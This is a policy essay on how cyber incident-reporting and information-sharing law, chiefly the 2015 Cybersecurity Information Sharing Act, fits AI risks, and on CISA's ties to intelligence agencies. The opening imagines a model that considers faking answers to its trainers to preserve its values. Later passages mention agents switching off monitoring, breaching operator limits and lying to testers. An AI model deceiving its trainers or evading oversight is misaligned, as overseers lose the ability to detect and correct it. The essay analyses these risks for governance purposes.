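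In the last case, a model writes in its working notes during training that its trainers are trying to change what it values. It considers giving the answers they want so that they will leave it alone, but then drops the idea and answers normally. This is not a control incident, because the model took no significant action and breached no control. It is not a cybersecurity incident either, because no system or data was in danger. Raunak and Cihon's category for harm caused by AI doesn't apply, because nobody was harmed.

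The wording still leaves some room for a developer to record the episode as a near-miss, on the grounds that a model with such thoughts could foreseeably act on them. But the agencies describe near-misses as a way to find gaps in controls, and no control came close to failing here. A company that didn't want to report the episode could easily explain why it didn't have to.

If the model does give its trainers the answers they want in order to keep its goals, the training will look successful from outside. The model has answered questions correctly, as instructed, so there is still no visible breach that would meet the agencies' definition. Many people who worry about misalignment consider this close to the worst case, because the developer would release the model believing that the training had worked.

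### What evidence about misalignment requires

An investigator needs logs and a clear account of the agent's task to decide whether a control incident has happened. Deciding whether a model is misaligned before anything happens takes different evidence, and a lot of it. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, for example, is 186 pages long. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, it covers three threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

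The part on misalignment is an argument with eight main claims. Anthropic argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly, that expected harm from the misalignment it knows about is low, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from certain kinds of misalignment. The hardest claim to support is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely.

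Anthropic supports that claim with four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, an examination of how the company trained the current models, and direct tests of those models' alignment. Each argument alone supports only a verdict of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The stronger conclusion depends on combining them, which works only if they could not all be wrong for the same reason. If each argument independently cut the odds of hidden misalignment to a third, the four together would cut them by a factor of 81. But the arguments from experience with earlier models and from tests of current ones both depend on people's ability to notice misalignment, so both weaken if models can hide it.

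Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. They believed this mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train the models well. They judged Anthropic's report far from sufficient to rule out misalignment with confidence, and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

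This verdict should worry anyone who hopes to certify alignment the way one certifies a firewall. METR accepted the conclusion for a reason that will weaken as models improve. A company can patch a server and scan it again to confirm that the flaw is gone, but it can't yet do anything similar for a model's aims, and more security controls wouldn't change that.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the risk report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

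METR has sometimes received more information. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it received an unredacted copy and other materials. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of misalignment risks from the agents they use internally. Such work requires companies to share material they would normally keep confidential, and they may not let the public see it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerned a different risk, that AI would speed up AI research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

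To assess misalignment, an agency would need ongoing access to training records, private test results and the models' written reasoning, and staff who could tell when a reassuring result is weak evidence. CISA's standard methods provide neither. Scanning the internet for vulnerable machines won't reveal what a model has learned, and a report filed after a break-in comes too late to determine whether a model is misaligned.

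A different reporting rule could narrow the gap. Some researchers have proposed that AI companies submit a formal argument that a model is safe enough, then report any event that weakens a claim in it. Under this rule, a company would have to report the discovery that its model had considered misleading its trainers, even though nothing had been damaged, because the model's notes would be evidence against a claim that hidden misalignment is very unlikely. But whoever received the report would have to understand the original argument well enough to judge how much of it still held.

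Johnson reports that critics have asked why AI companies rely on small nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research instead of established cybersecurity firms. The critics have a point about checking test environments, since an experienced security firm might well have noticed that a supposedly sealed simulation was connected to the internet. But such a firm would be less able to judge whether a model behaved perfectly in the simulation because it had detected the simulation.

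## The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 as a template for AI threat sharing

A developer that warns others about an attack, or about one of its own agents breaking into someone's network, faces legal risks. Customers might sue over data in the warning, a regulator might treat it as an admission of wrongdoing, and sharing confidential information with competitors might raise antitrust concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act) removes much of this risk for ordinary cyber threats. It already covers some AI cases, and advocates who want developers to share more could ask Congress to extend it to others.

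### What a company can share and what it gets in return

The U.S. Congress passed the 2015 Act as the first part of a larger law, the *Cybersecurity Act of 2015*. Before then, according to GAO's *Implementation of CISA 2015*, companies had no readily available way to share information about cyber threats. The Act allows, but doesn't require, companies to share this information with one another, with state and local governments and with federal agencies, as long as the purpose is to protect computer systems or the information on them. It doesn't cover sharing with foreign governments, so a developer can't rely on it when sending a threat warning to the UK AI Security Institute.

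The Act covers two kinds of information. A *cyber threat indicator* is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as the address of a malicious website, a method of getting past a security control, a weakness in a program, or a description of the stolen information. A *defensive measure* is something that detects, prevents or reduces a threat, such as a filter that blocks a malicious file. Measures that break into or damage someone else's computers don't qualify, so a victim can't use the Act to justify a counterattack.

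Both terms depend on what counts as a cybersecurity threat. Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), an audit by the inspectors general of the agencies involved, summarizes the definition. A threat is anything done on or through a computer system that could lead to an "unauthorized effort" to harm a system's confidentiality, integrity, availability or overall security. The definition excludes speech protected by the First Amendment.

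Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. If criminals send its staff a fraudulent email, for example, the company can normally share the sender's address and the malicious link but should leave out the recipients' names. DHS and DOJ's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) advises companies on how to share under the Act. An AI developer would often find removing personal information harder than a bank would, because the developer's best evidence may be a long conversation in which a user also discusses their health or their employer.

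In return, a company that follows the rules gets several protections:

- nobody can sue it for sharing or receiving the information;
- exchanging the information with a competitor doesn't violate antitrust law;
- members of the public can't obtain the information through federal or state public-records requests;
- regulators can't use it to take action against the company's lawful activities, though it may inform new cybersecurity rules;
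- the company keeps its legal privileges and its trade secrets.

The Act's protection from lawsuits covers only the sharing itself. If a developer's AI agent breaks into a hospital's network and the developer tells CISA how it happened, the hospital can't sue over the report, but it can still sue over the break-in.

A company's protection from lawsuits also depends on how it shares information with the federal government. It generally has to report to its own federal regulator or use the Department of Homeland Security's channel, which accepts emails and web forms as well as automated reports. A company that goes straight to the NSA may get some of the Act's other protections but not this one. Congress clearly wanted companies to deal with a civilian agency. The President can designate a second channel, but the Act bars putting it in the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

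The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) contrasts the Act with CIRCIA, an incident-reporting law whose requirements haven't taken effect. CIRCIA will require occasional reports to the government about events that have already happened. The 2015 Act supports continuous information sharing among all participants to prevent future attacks.

### Who receives the data

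CISA runs the automated part of the channel, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS). A participant signs an agreement and connects a server to CISA's. The participant's security equipment can then send and receive indicators in a standard format without anyone having to read them first. If one bank detects a malicious address, another bank's firewall could block it soon afterwards. CISA doesn't charge for the service.

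The Act requires the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, to pass indicators automatically to a group of "appropriate Federal entities". The U.S. Code lists seven, including the Department of Defense and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The Intelligence Community OIG found that three parts of the Defense Department received AIS data in 2023 and 2024: the NSA, the department's Cyber Crime Center, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which makes maps and analyses imagery for the military and the intelligence agencies. A coordination centre under the Director of National Intelligence also transferred more than 2,300 indicators from AIS by hand in 2023 and almost 6,000 in 2024.

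An AI developer that reports a threat to CISA through AIS should therefore assume that the NSA can read the report. However, the Department of Homeland Security inspector general's audit *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) notes that CISA needs a company's consent before revealing its identity to other federal agencies. The Act also limits agencies to using the information for cybersecurity, responding to threats of death or serious harm, and investigating certain crimes, including espionage and the theft of trade secrets. It does not list breaking into foreign networks as a permitted use.

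These limits are worth having, but outsiders can't easily check that agencies obey them. An analyst who learns of a new weakness from a company's report will still know about it when a colleague on the offensive side asks for ideas. The inspectors general concluded that agencies had used the information appropriately, and senior prosecutors generally couldn't recall using any of it as evidence in a criminal case. However, the audit relied partly on interviews with the agencies' own officials, and it mainly tested whether the information had helped to reduce threats and whether it contained personal data.

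Sharing information through CISA changes who the company deals with and which protections it gets, but the information may still reach the same recipients. This hardly matters for a list of malicious web addresses, but it matters much more for a technique that makes a leading model write effective attack software, because a military cyber unit could use it too. A developer with information like that might do better to speak to CISA's staff directly and agree on who may see it, instead of putting it into an automated feed.

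### The record of automated sharing

The DHS OIG audit includes yearly figures for the programme.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

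Participation fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024, from 252 to 87 non-federal participants and from 52 to 18 federal ones. The auditors blamed inadequate outreach by CISA, which had still not finished carrying out an earlier recommendation to recruit and keep participants.

The volume of data depends on a few large contributors. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reported that the number of indicators fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because one federal agency stopped sharing. That agency had supplied about 9 million. The recovery in 2024 came mainly from one cybersecurity platform that joined in March. It added more than 4 million indicators to the collection for federal agencies and more than 4 million to the collection for all participants, though many of these may well have been the same indicators counted twice. Without this platform,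 the 2024 total would have been closer to 2 million than 10 million.

The number of indicators shared is also a poor measure of usefulness, since a single indicator may be just a web address that an attacker abandoned last week. DHS OIG (2022) found limited progress on quality in 2019 and 2020, when participation was still growing. More recently, the Commerce Department told the inspectors general that many AIS indicators lacked the context needed to tell whether they were still relevant. A Treasury security team said information from CISA arrived weeks or months after the attackers had been active. CISA has since begun attaching a score to each indicator so participants can filter out the weaker ones.

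Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) costs about $1 million a month to run. Auditors contacted 135 participants, and only 10 gave any feedback. The private participants they interviewed called the service useful and effective, but participants who had stopped paying attention to it were probably less likely to answer.

This poor record is mainly that of one computer system, AIS. The Act also protects companies that warn each other by email, over the phone or through an industry group, and nobody counts those warnings, so the decline of AIS doesn't show that the legal protections have failed. It is better evidence about the technology, which AI safety advocates shouldn't want to copy anyway, because a finding that a model conceals its mistakes from its supervisors won't fit into the format for a malicious web address. A few well-explained reports would be more useful than millions of indicators,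 but the recipient would need someone who could understand them.

### Two lapses and another deadline

Congress set the Act to expire after ten years, on 30 September 2025. A government shutdown began the next day, and the Act lapsed for about six weeks before a temporary funding law renewed it until 30 January 2026. It then lapsed again for a few days. Congress next extended it to 30 September 2026, and later to 11 December in another temporary funding law, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

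Few people in Washington seem to want the Act to expire. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that a long-term extension has support from both parties. The House Homeland Security Committee unanimously approved a bill in 2025 to renew the Act until 2035 with some changes. In the Senate, Democrat Gary Peters has sponsored two bipartisan bills to extend it for the same period. The Trump administration's cyber officials also want a straightforward extension.

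Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked them. Paul wants any long-term renewal to include an amendment against government pressure on social media companies because he objects to CISA's earlier work on online speech. Peters has accused Paul of confusing the Act with the agency, which has the same abbreviation. The Act contains no power to police what people post.

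Supporters have tried to get around Paul by using the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reported that 35 business groups wrote to the bill's negotiators asking for a ten-year extension. The groups argued that AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws so quickly that defenders need to share information faster. The House version of the bill includes the extension, but the Senate version doesn't, and Paul has objected to similar attempts.

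On 23 November, Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) still gave the Act's expiry date as 11 December. In early December Congress was still working on the defence bill, and there was no sign of a separate extension. If neither is enacted in time, the Act will lapse a third time. A change of committee leadership in January could end the dispute, but only after the deadline.

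A lapse wouldn't expose companies to lawsuits over what they had already shared, because the Act continues to protect earlier actions. CISA could probably also keep AIS running under its other powers. The Congressional Research Service expects a lapse mainly to reduce companies' willingness to share. It warns that the market for outside security services could also suffer, because providers rely on the Act when they monitor their clients' networks.

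So far the effect seems to have been modest. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange intelligence about attacks, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing. But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations that were new to it. Most AI developers would be in that group. A security firm that has shared intelligence for ten years may carry on through a short lapse, but a developer setting up its first sharing agreement has good reason to wait until it knows whether the law will be in force next month.

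### How the definitions apply to AI

The Act doesn't specifically address AI, so a developer's lawyers would have to apply definitions that Congress wrote with ordinary software in mind. Whether those definitions cover an event depends on the kind of event.

Theft of model weights is the easiest case for the Act to cover, because copying weights without permission harms the confidentiality of information on a computer system. The developer can tell CISA, a competitor or both how the thief got in, which network addresses and programs they used, and which files they took.

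A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Under the Act, a cyber threat indicator can be a method of defeating a "security control", meaning a measure that protects a system or its information. A jailbreak that makes an agent reveal customers' records defeats a security control. One that makes a chatbot explain how to grow a dangerous virus may not, because it endangers people elsewhere but leaves the chatbot's servers and data as safe as before. A lawyer could argue that this jailbreak harms the model's integrity by making it act against its design. That argument might succeed, but a cautious company wouldn't want to depend on it. Much of what worries AI safety researchers about jailbreaks may therefore fall outside the definition.

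A competitor can open thousands of fake accounts, ask a model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers. AI companies call this a distillation attack. It fits awkwardly with the Act, whose definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes any action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service". The same wording limits the related term "cybersecurity risk" in the U.S. Code (2024). Congress didn't want companies to treat ordinary customers as attackers for violating the terms of service.

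The exclusion depends heavily on the words "solely" and "consumer". Someone copying a model who uses stolen payment cards, or defeats checks that block users from certain countries, has done more than break the terms of service. Contracts for business customers may not count as consumer terms at all. But someone who opens accounts under false names, pays for them and asks permitted questions comes close to the conduct Congress excluded. Even without the exclusion, the developer would have to show that the questions threatened the confidentiality or integrity of its system, though the system had only answered them as designed.

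The Act's definition of a threat can cover a control incident, in which an AI agent breaches its operator's limits without instruction, because it refers to an unauthorised effort but doesn't require a human attacker. If an agent breaks into another company's network, its developer can probably share the method it used, the weakness it exploited and the traces it left. An agent that switches off its own monitoring has also defeated a security control, even if it never leaves the developer's servers. The furniture shop's split payment is harder to fit under the definition, because the agent had permission to use the payment system and did it no obvious harm.

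Suppose a developer finds that its new model lies to testers about whether it has finished a task, but the model hasn't attacked a system or defeated a security control. The developer could describe only the model's behaviour, which is not a cyber threat indicator, so the Act would not protect the developer for telling CISA or a competitor. The Act could apply if the model had lied to obtain a password or hide an intrusion, but it would then protect the information because of the intrusion rather than the lie.

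Daniel takes a similar view of how far the Act reaches. He told Roll Call that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover "a lot of what we need for AI", but that the statute would "absolutely" benefit from an update for things like distillation attacks. He would like Congress to renew the Act as it stands for a few years and use the time to revise it. This is sensible, because Congress hasn't managed to agree even on an unchanged renewal, and a dispute about the meaning of "jailbreak" could make agreement harder. But a definition that covers distillation would mainly protect the developers' property, so someone would have to ask separately for one that covers deceptive models.

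### Other channels for AI warnings

CISA has tried to make the existing law easier for AI companies to use. Its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative published an AI playbook in January 2025, after two exercises in which companies and agencies rehearsed their response to an AI security incident. The playbook has checklists of what to include in a report and explains what CISA will do with the information, such as checking it and passing it on to others who may be at risk. Companies can mark how widely a report may circulate. But the playbook doesn't create any legal protection, so companies that use it still have to rely on the 2015 Act, with the same gaps.

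In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center to share information about AI security threats with operators of critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Cyber Director. Banks, hospitals and electricity companies have had centres like this for years, usually run by the industry itself. The AI centre still appears to be at the planning stage. Because it is meant to serve infrastructure operators, it may be more useful to a power company that buys AI than to researchers who want to know whether a new model deceives people.

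The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in March 2025 that all its members had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information: flaws in models or their safeguards, including jailbreaks; threats such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The third category has no equivalent in the 2015 Act, because a company may find such a capability without anyone attacking its systems.

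| Channel | Main users | Information about a model's own behaviour | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Indicator Sharing | Agencies and companies of any kind | Practically none | The 2015 Act |
| CISA's AI playbook | AI companies and CISA's other partners | Only if it bears on a security incident or flaw | The 2015 Act, where its definitions apply |
| Planned AI centre | Operators of critical infrastructure | Unclear | Probably the 2015 Act, where its definitions apply |
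| Frontier Model Forum | Leading AI developers | Dangerous capabilities and some flaws | A private agreement, plus the 2015 Act where its definitions apply |

The Forum's members have the expertise to understand a worrying test result, which CISA mostly lacks. But they choose what to share and with whom, and the public learns little about the agreement, including how often it produces warnings. The agreement also can't bind a developer that hasn't joined, and a government that wants to know about a dangerous model has to rely on someone volunteering the information.

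### What Congress shouldn't copy

The simplest way to adapt the Act would be to add a category for information about dangerous behaviour by AI models. A developer could then report a deceptive model to CISA, or more plausibly to CAISI, with the same protections it gets for reporting a malicious web address. This would remove one excuse for not reporting, but it would also create a problem that rarely arises with ordinary threat data.

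When a bank shares an attacker's address, the danger comes from the attacker, so the government has little reason to punish the bank and gives up almost nothing by promising not to use the information against it. But a developer that reports that its model deceives people is reporting a danger in its own product. If Congress simply copied the Act's rule on regulatory use, a regulator could learn about a dangerous model and then be unable to use the report to stop its release. A developer might even report bad results early to get that protection.

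Congress could avoid this by separating the protections. It could shield a developer from lawsuits over the report and keep dangerous technical details secret, while still letting a regulator investigate what it learned. CIRCIA's limit on enforcement works roughly this way, since regulators can still act on other evidence. Developers would share less than under complete protection, but a report is also less useful if nobody may act on it. The greater the possible harm, the more weight Congress should give to letting regulators act.

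The exemption from public-records requests also needs more thought, because secrecy makes more sense for an unrepaired flaw than for the number of developers that have reported deceptive models or how often their safeguards failed. Congress could require the receiving agency to publish figures like these without naming the companies.

### Antitrust and agreements to slow down

AI developers have another reason to want legal protection. In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, the Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued the four companies, alleging that their leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said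 that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

The 2015 Act wouldn't help companies much if they jointly decided to delay releasing models. Its antitrust exemption covers exchanges of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures, and help with preventing or investigating a cyber threat. Congress also stated that the Act doesn't permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts, or exchanges of information about future competitive plans. A joint delay would reduce what customers can buy, an effect that antitrust law exists to prevent, whatever the reason for the decision.

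| What competing developers do | The 2015 Act's exemption | An exemption extended to safety information |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other how thieves tried to steal weights | Covers it | Covers it |
| Help a competitor investigate an intrusion | Covers it | Covers it |
| Exchange results from tests for deception | Probably doesn't cover it | Covers it |
| Tell each other when they will release their next models | Doesn't cover it | Probably wouldn't cover it |
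| Agree to delay a release until both models pass a test | Doesn't cover it | Wouldn't cover it unless Congress said so |

Exchanging test results may be legal even without an exemption. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an information exchange against the harm to competition, and in 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The 2015 Act made that assurance law. A similar statement about safety tests would be quicker to obtain than a statute. This approach has some support among the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

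Even a clear law may not reassure every company. Ten years after Congress exempted the sharing of cyber threat information from antitrust law, Justice Department officials told the Intelligence Community OIG that some companies still believed it could raise antitrust issues. Lawyers at AI companies are likely to be at least as cautious, especially while the subscribers' lawsuit continues.

Test results also tend to reveal a developer's plans. A developer that shares an alarming result about an unreleased model tells its competitors roughly how far along it is, and perhaps that it will have to delay. If a competitor then delays its own model, a plaintiff could argue that the two agreed to delay. An exemption could make this less likely by requiring developers to share results through an independent body that removes names and dates, though with so few leading developers, the others could often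 guess whose model it was.

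## How separate the defensive agencies are from intelligence and offence

CISA's distance from spies and military hackers is one of the main reasons to prefer it to other security partners. But CISA writes most of its AI guidance with agencies that belong to intelligence services, and in 2026 its parent department took on some of the government's offensive work.

### Where countries put cyber defence

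The UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand each keep their cyber defence agency inside a signals intelligence service, whose main job is to intercept foreign communications. The laws governing these services cover both missions. Britain's Intelligence Services Act of 1994 lets GCHQ interfere with equipment that gives off electronic signals and advise on protecting information. Canada's 2019 law gives its service five tasks, including collecting foreign intelligence, defending networks and carrying out "active cyber operations" against foreign targets.

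The United States, Germany, France and Singapore have put their main civilian cybersecurity agencies outside the bodies responsible for intelligence and offence. France set up ANSSI by decree in 2009 under the Prime Minister, while the armed forces and the foreign intelligence service, which do the hacking, answer to the defence minister.

| Agency | Parent body | Offensive mission nearby | Power over companies | Work on AI |
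|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC (UK) | GCHQ | Yes; GCHQ helps run the National Cyber Force | Advises only | Led the 2023 guidelines |
| Australian Cyber Security Centre | Australian Signals Directorate | Yes, in the same service | Emergency intervention, if a minister authorises it | Led the 2026 guidance on AI agents |
| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Communications Security Establishment | Yes, in the same service | Advises only | Co-author of joint guidance |
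| NCSC (New Zealand) | Government Communications Security Bureau | Intelligence collection, but no declared offensive force | Reviews changes to telecoms networks | Co-author of joint guidance |
| CISA (US) | Department of Homeland Security | Since August 2026, elsewhere in the department | Can find out who owns a vulnerable system | Co-author of most joint guidance |
| BSI (Germany) | Interior ministry | Police hacking, under the same ministry | Can inspect and fine | Criteria for auditing AI cloud services |
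| ANSSI (France) | Prime Minister's defence and security secretariat | No; under the defence ministry | Checks binding rules for vital operators | Belongs to the national AI evaluation institute |
| CSA (Singapore) | Prime Minister's Office | No; in the armed forces | Can give orders to owners of critical systems | Guidelines on securing AI systems |

Defensive agencies outside the intelligence services generally have more power over companies than those inside them, but CISA is the exception. It lacks the NCSC's direct access to secret intelligence, and it can't inspect or fine companies as Germany's BSI can. Advocates who want a defensive partner that can also give companies orders might do better with the BSI or France's ANSSI.

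An agency can also be less separate than its place in government suggests. In 2015 the German news site Netzpolitik published internal documents indicating that BSI staff had helped develop the software that federal police use to spy on suspects' computers. The coalition that took office in 2021 promised to make the BSI more independent of the interior ministry, but collapsed before doing so. In Singapore, the head of the CSA became the defence ministry's cyber chief in 2017 while keeping his civilian job.

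### The case for combining them

All four countries in the first group moved civilian defensive work into their signals intelligence services between 2016 and 2023. Britain went first, in 2016. Several bodies there, including an emergency response team in the Cabinet Office, had been advising companies, and the government wanted a single centre that could draw on GCHQ's expertise. Australia and Canada made similar changes in 2018. New Zealand moved its response team out of the business ministry in 2023, so that victims would no longer have to work out which agency to call.

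Intelligence can be very useful to a defender. Suppose GCHQ reads a foreign hacking group's messages and learns that its next target is a hospital. Colleagues at the NCSC can find out quickly and warn the hospital without explaining how they know. A separate agency may have to wait while the intelligence service decides what it can safely pass on. To shorten the wait, American law lets the NSA and the CIA lend analysts to CISA, but CISA still depends on those agencies' willingness to share.

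Skilled people are also scarce. Someone who knows how to break into a phone usually knows how to protect one, and governments pay much less than technology companies for either skill. A small country such as New Zealand would struggle to staff a good team for each.

Four governments have chosen to combine the missions, which is reasonable evidence that doing so is convenient. It is weaker evidence that combining them makes a country safer, because nobody seems to have compared the results carefully. The four also share intelligence with one another and with the United States, so they may have copied a familiar model.

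### The case for keeping them apart

A company may hesitate to show its systems to an organisation whose work includes breaking into systems, and the company's foreign customers may be even more wary. An intelligence service also has a reason not to disclose a software flaw that its own hackers could use, so its defensive staff may be overruled when they want to tell the maker.

France has defended separation as a principle. Its 2018 cyber defence review contrasted the French model with the British and American ones and argued that keeping defence apart from offence made it easier for companies to accept the state's help. The same review set up a centre where ANSSI, the military and the intelligence services coordinate during a crisis, so the French government evidently thought that separate agencies could still share information.

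The United States has debated whether to separate the NSA's defensive work from its intelligence work. In December 2013 a panel that President Obama had appointed after Edward Snowden's leaks recommended moving the NSA's defensive directorate into an agency of its own. Obama left it where it was, and in 2016 the NSA merged it with the side that collects intelligence. Three years later the NSA set up a new Cybersecurity Directorate, partly to make its defensive work visible to outsiders again, which suggests that even the NSA, which favoured combining the two, thought the merger had gone too far.

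Australia's experience suggests that companies worry about regulators as well as spies. Officials at the Australian Signals Directorate complained that companies under attack let their lawyers delay talking to the agency. Parliament responded in 2024 by limiting how information that companies volunteered could be used, mainly to stop regulators from using it against them. Such a law would not have helped much if fear of espionage had been the main obstacle.

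For AI safety, how close a defensive agency should be to intelligence depends on the risk. An intelligence service may be the only body that learns a foreign government has copied a model's weights, so advocates who worry mainly about theft have good reason to want close links with one. Secret intelligence helps much less with misalignment, because the evidence comes from developers' own tests and logs. The trust of companies and researchers matters more there, so the case for a separate agency is stronger.

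### Japan's active cyber defence law

Japan has chosen something in between. Its former cybersecurity centre mostly coordinated and advised, and the constitution's protection of private communications made monitoring difficult. In May 2025 parliament passed a law on "active cyber defence", which takes effect in stages up to 2027. The law lets the government analyse technical data, such as network addresses, from communications that cross Japan's borders, but not the content of messages. It also lets police and the Self-Defence Forces break into and disable servers that attackers are using, normally with advance approval from an independent commission.

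In July 2025 Japan replaced the old centre with a National Cybersecurity Office. The office doesn't carry out intrusions itself, so Japan still keeps its defenders and intruders in separate organisations, but the office coordinates both. The law also requires operators of important infrastructure to report incidents. A power company's report could therefore help the office warn other power companies and help the police choose a server to disable.

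The Japanese law at least makes this connection public and has an outside body approve intrusions. CISA's connections to offence are looser, but outsiders would find it harder to tell if those connections tightened.

### Who writes CISA's guidance on AI

CISA rarely leads work on AI guidance alone. The NSA contributed to all six of the main joint documents, and a unit of a signals intelligence service led or co-led at least five of them.

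| Document | Who led it, as far as is known | CISA's part |
|---|---|---|
| Secure development guidelines (2023) | The UK's NCSC, with CISA | Helped to lead |
| Deployment guidance (2024) | NSA | Co-author |
| Data security paper (2025) | Apparently the NSA | Co-author |
| AI in industrial equipment (2025) | CISA and the Australian centre | Helped to lead |
| Adoption of AI agents (2026) | The Australian centre | Co-author |
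| Practices for control incidents (2026) | Unclear; NIST is first in the list of authors | Co-author |

In its press release on the 2023 guidelines, NSA (2023) listed the operators of national security systems, the Department of Defense and its suppliers among the intended users. Making AI more secure also makes it easier for armed forces to adopt, so advocates who help improve the guidance will probably contribute to that adoption, even if everything they write is about defence.

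It would be more worrying if the NSA had used the guidance to leave systems open to its own hackers. A well-known precedent for this suspicion is the standard NIST published in 2006 for generating the random numbers that encryption relies on, which included a method from the NSA. Whoever chose certain constants in that method could have kept a secret number that let them predict its output and read encrypted messages. Cryptographers pointed this out in 2007, but NIST withdrew the method only in 2014, after Snowden's documents had strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had kept such a number.

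Nothing similar is visible in the AI documents. Measures they recommend, such as encrypting models' weights, would make an intelligence service's work harder. The documents also leave most technical choices to the developer, which gives the NSA fewer places to hide a weakness than a standard that prescribes a particular method would. But readers can't tell from the text what an author left out, and the guidance would look the same if the NSA knew a way to extract a model's weights and hadn't told anyone.

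The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, is a good test of how much the parent body matters. It is written for organisations that measure how well AI agents can hack, sometimes with the models' safeguards switched off. It recommends working out in advance how an agent might misuse its tools, giving the agent credentials that expire quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on written instructions or the model's own safeguards to contain the agent.

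This advice is sound and might have prevented some of the intrusions by AI agents earlier in 2026. A military team developing AI agents for attacks would need the same kind of laboratory, and the directorate has offensive staff who could use one. This overlap isn't a reason to distrust the advice, since everyone can read it and it helps a safety researcher as much as a hacker. The advice shows that an agency inside an intelligence service can produce work that AI safety researchers would want.

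CISA's defensive work has stayed separate from offence at least once when a change in one could have affected the other. Early in 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly ordered a pause in offensive cyber operations against Russia during negotiations. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA: No Change on Defending Against Russian Cyber Threats*, the agency announced that its work against Russian hackers would continue as before. This is only CISA's word, but it is what one would hope to hear from a separate agency.

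### CISA's place in the 2026 cyber strategy

The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), published on 6 March, puts offence first. Under the first of its six pillars, the government will use the "full suite" of defensive and offensive operations and give companies incentives to find and disrupt adversaries' networks. Another pillar calls for AI agents that can expand "network defense and disruption". Two more cover federal networks and critical infrastructure, which are CISA's normal work.

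The strategy's main text does not assign CISA to support offensive operations, but this offers limited reassurance because the text doesn't assign tasks to any other agency by name either. In *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expected the departments of Defense, Justice and Homeland Security all to be involved. It noted that a promised action plan had not appeared with the strategy, and that it was unclear whether the administration would seek new offensive powers.

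A 2026 executive order gives CISA a defensive task, but has it work with a body whose role is not purely defensive. The White House issued the order, *Combating Cybercrime, Fraud, and Predatory Schemes Against American Citizens*, on the same day as the strategy. It called for an operational cell inside the National Coordination Center to deal with foreign criminal groups. According to *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Transnational Cybercrime*, CISA's task is to work with that centre to give state and local governments threat intelligence and help them withstand attacks.

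On 12 August the President went further with a memorandum that lets approved companies carry out surveillance and "Cyber Effects Operations" against foreign criminal groups under federal direction (Clarke, Daskal and Kelleher, *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime*, 2026). The National Coordination Center will run the programme under two executive directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, 2026).

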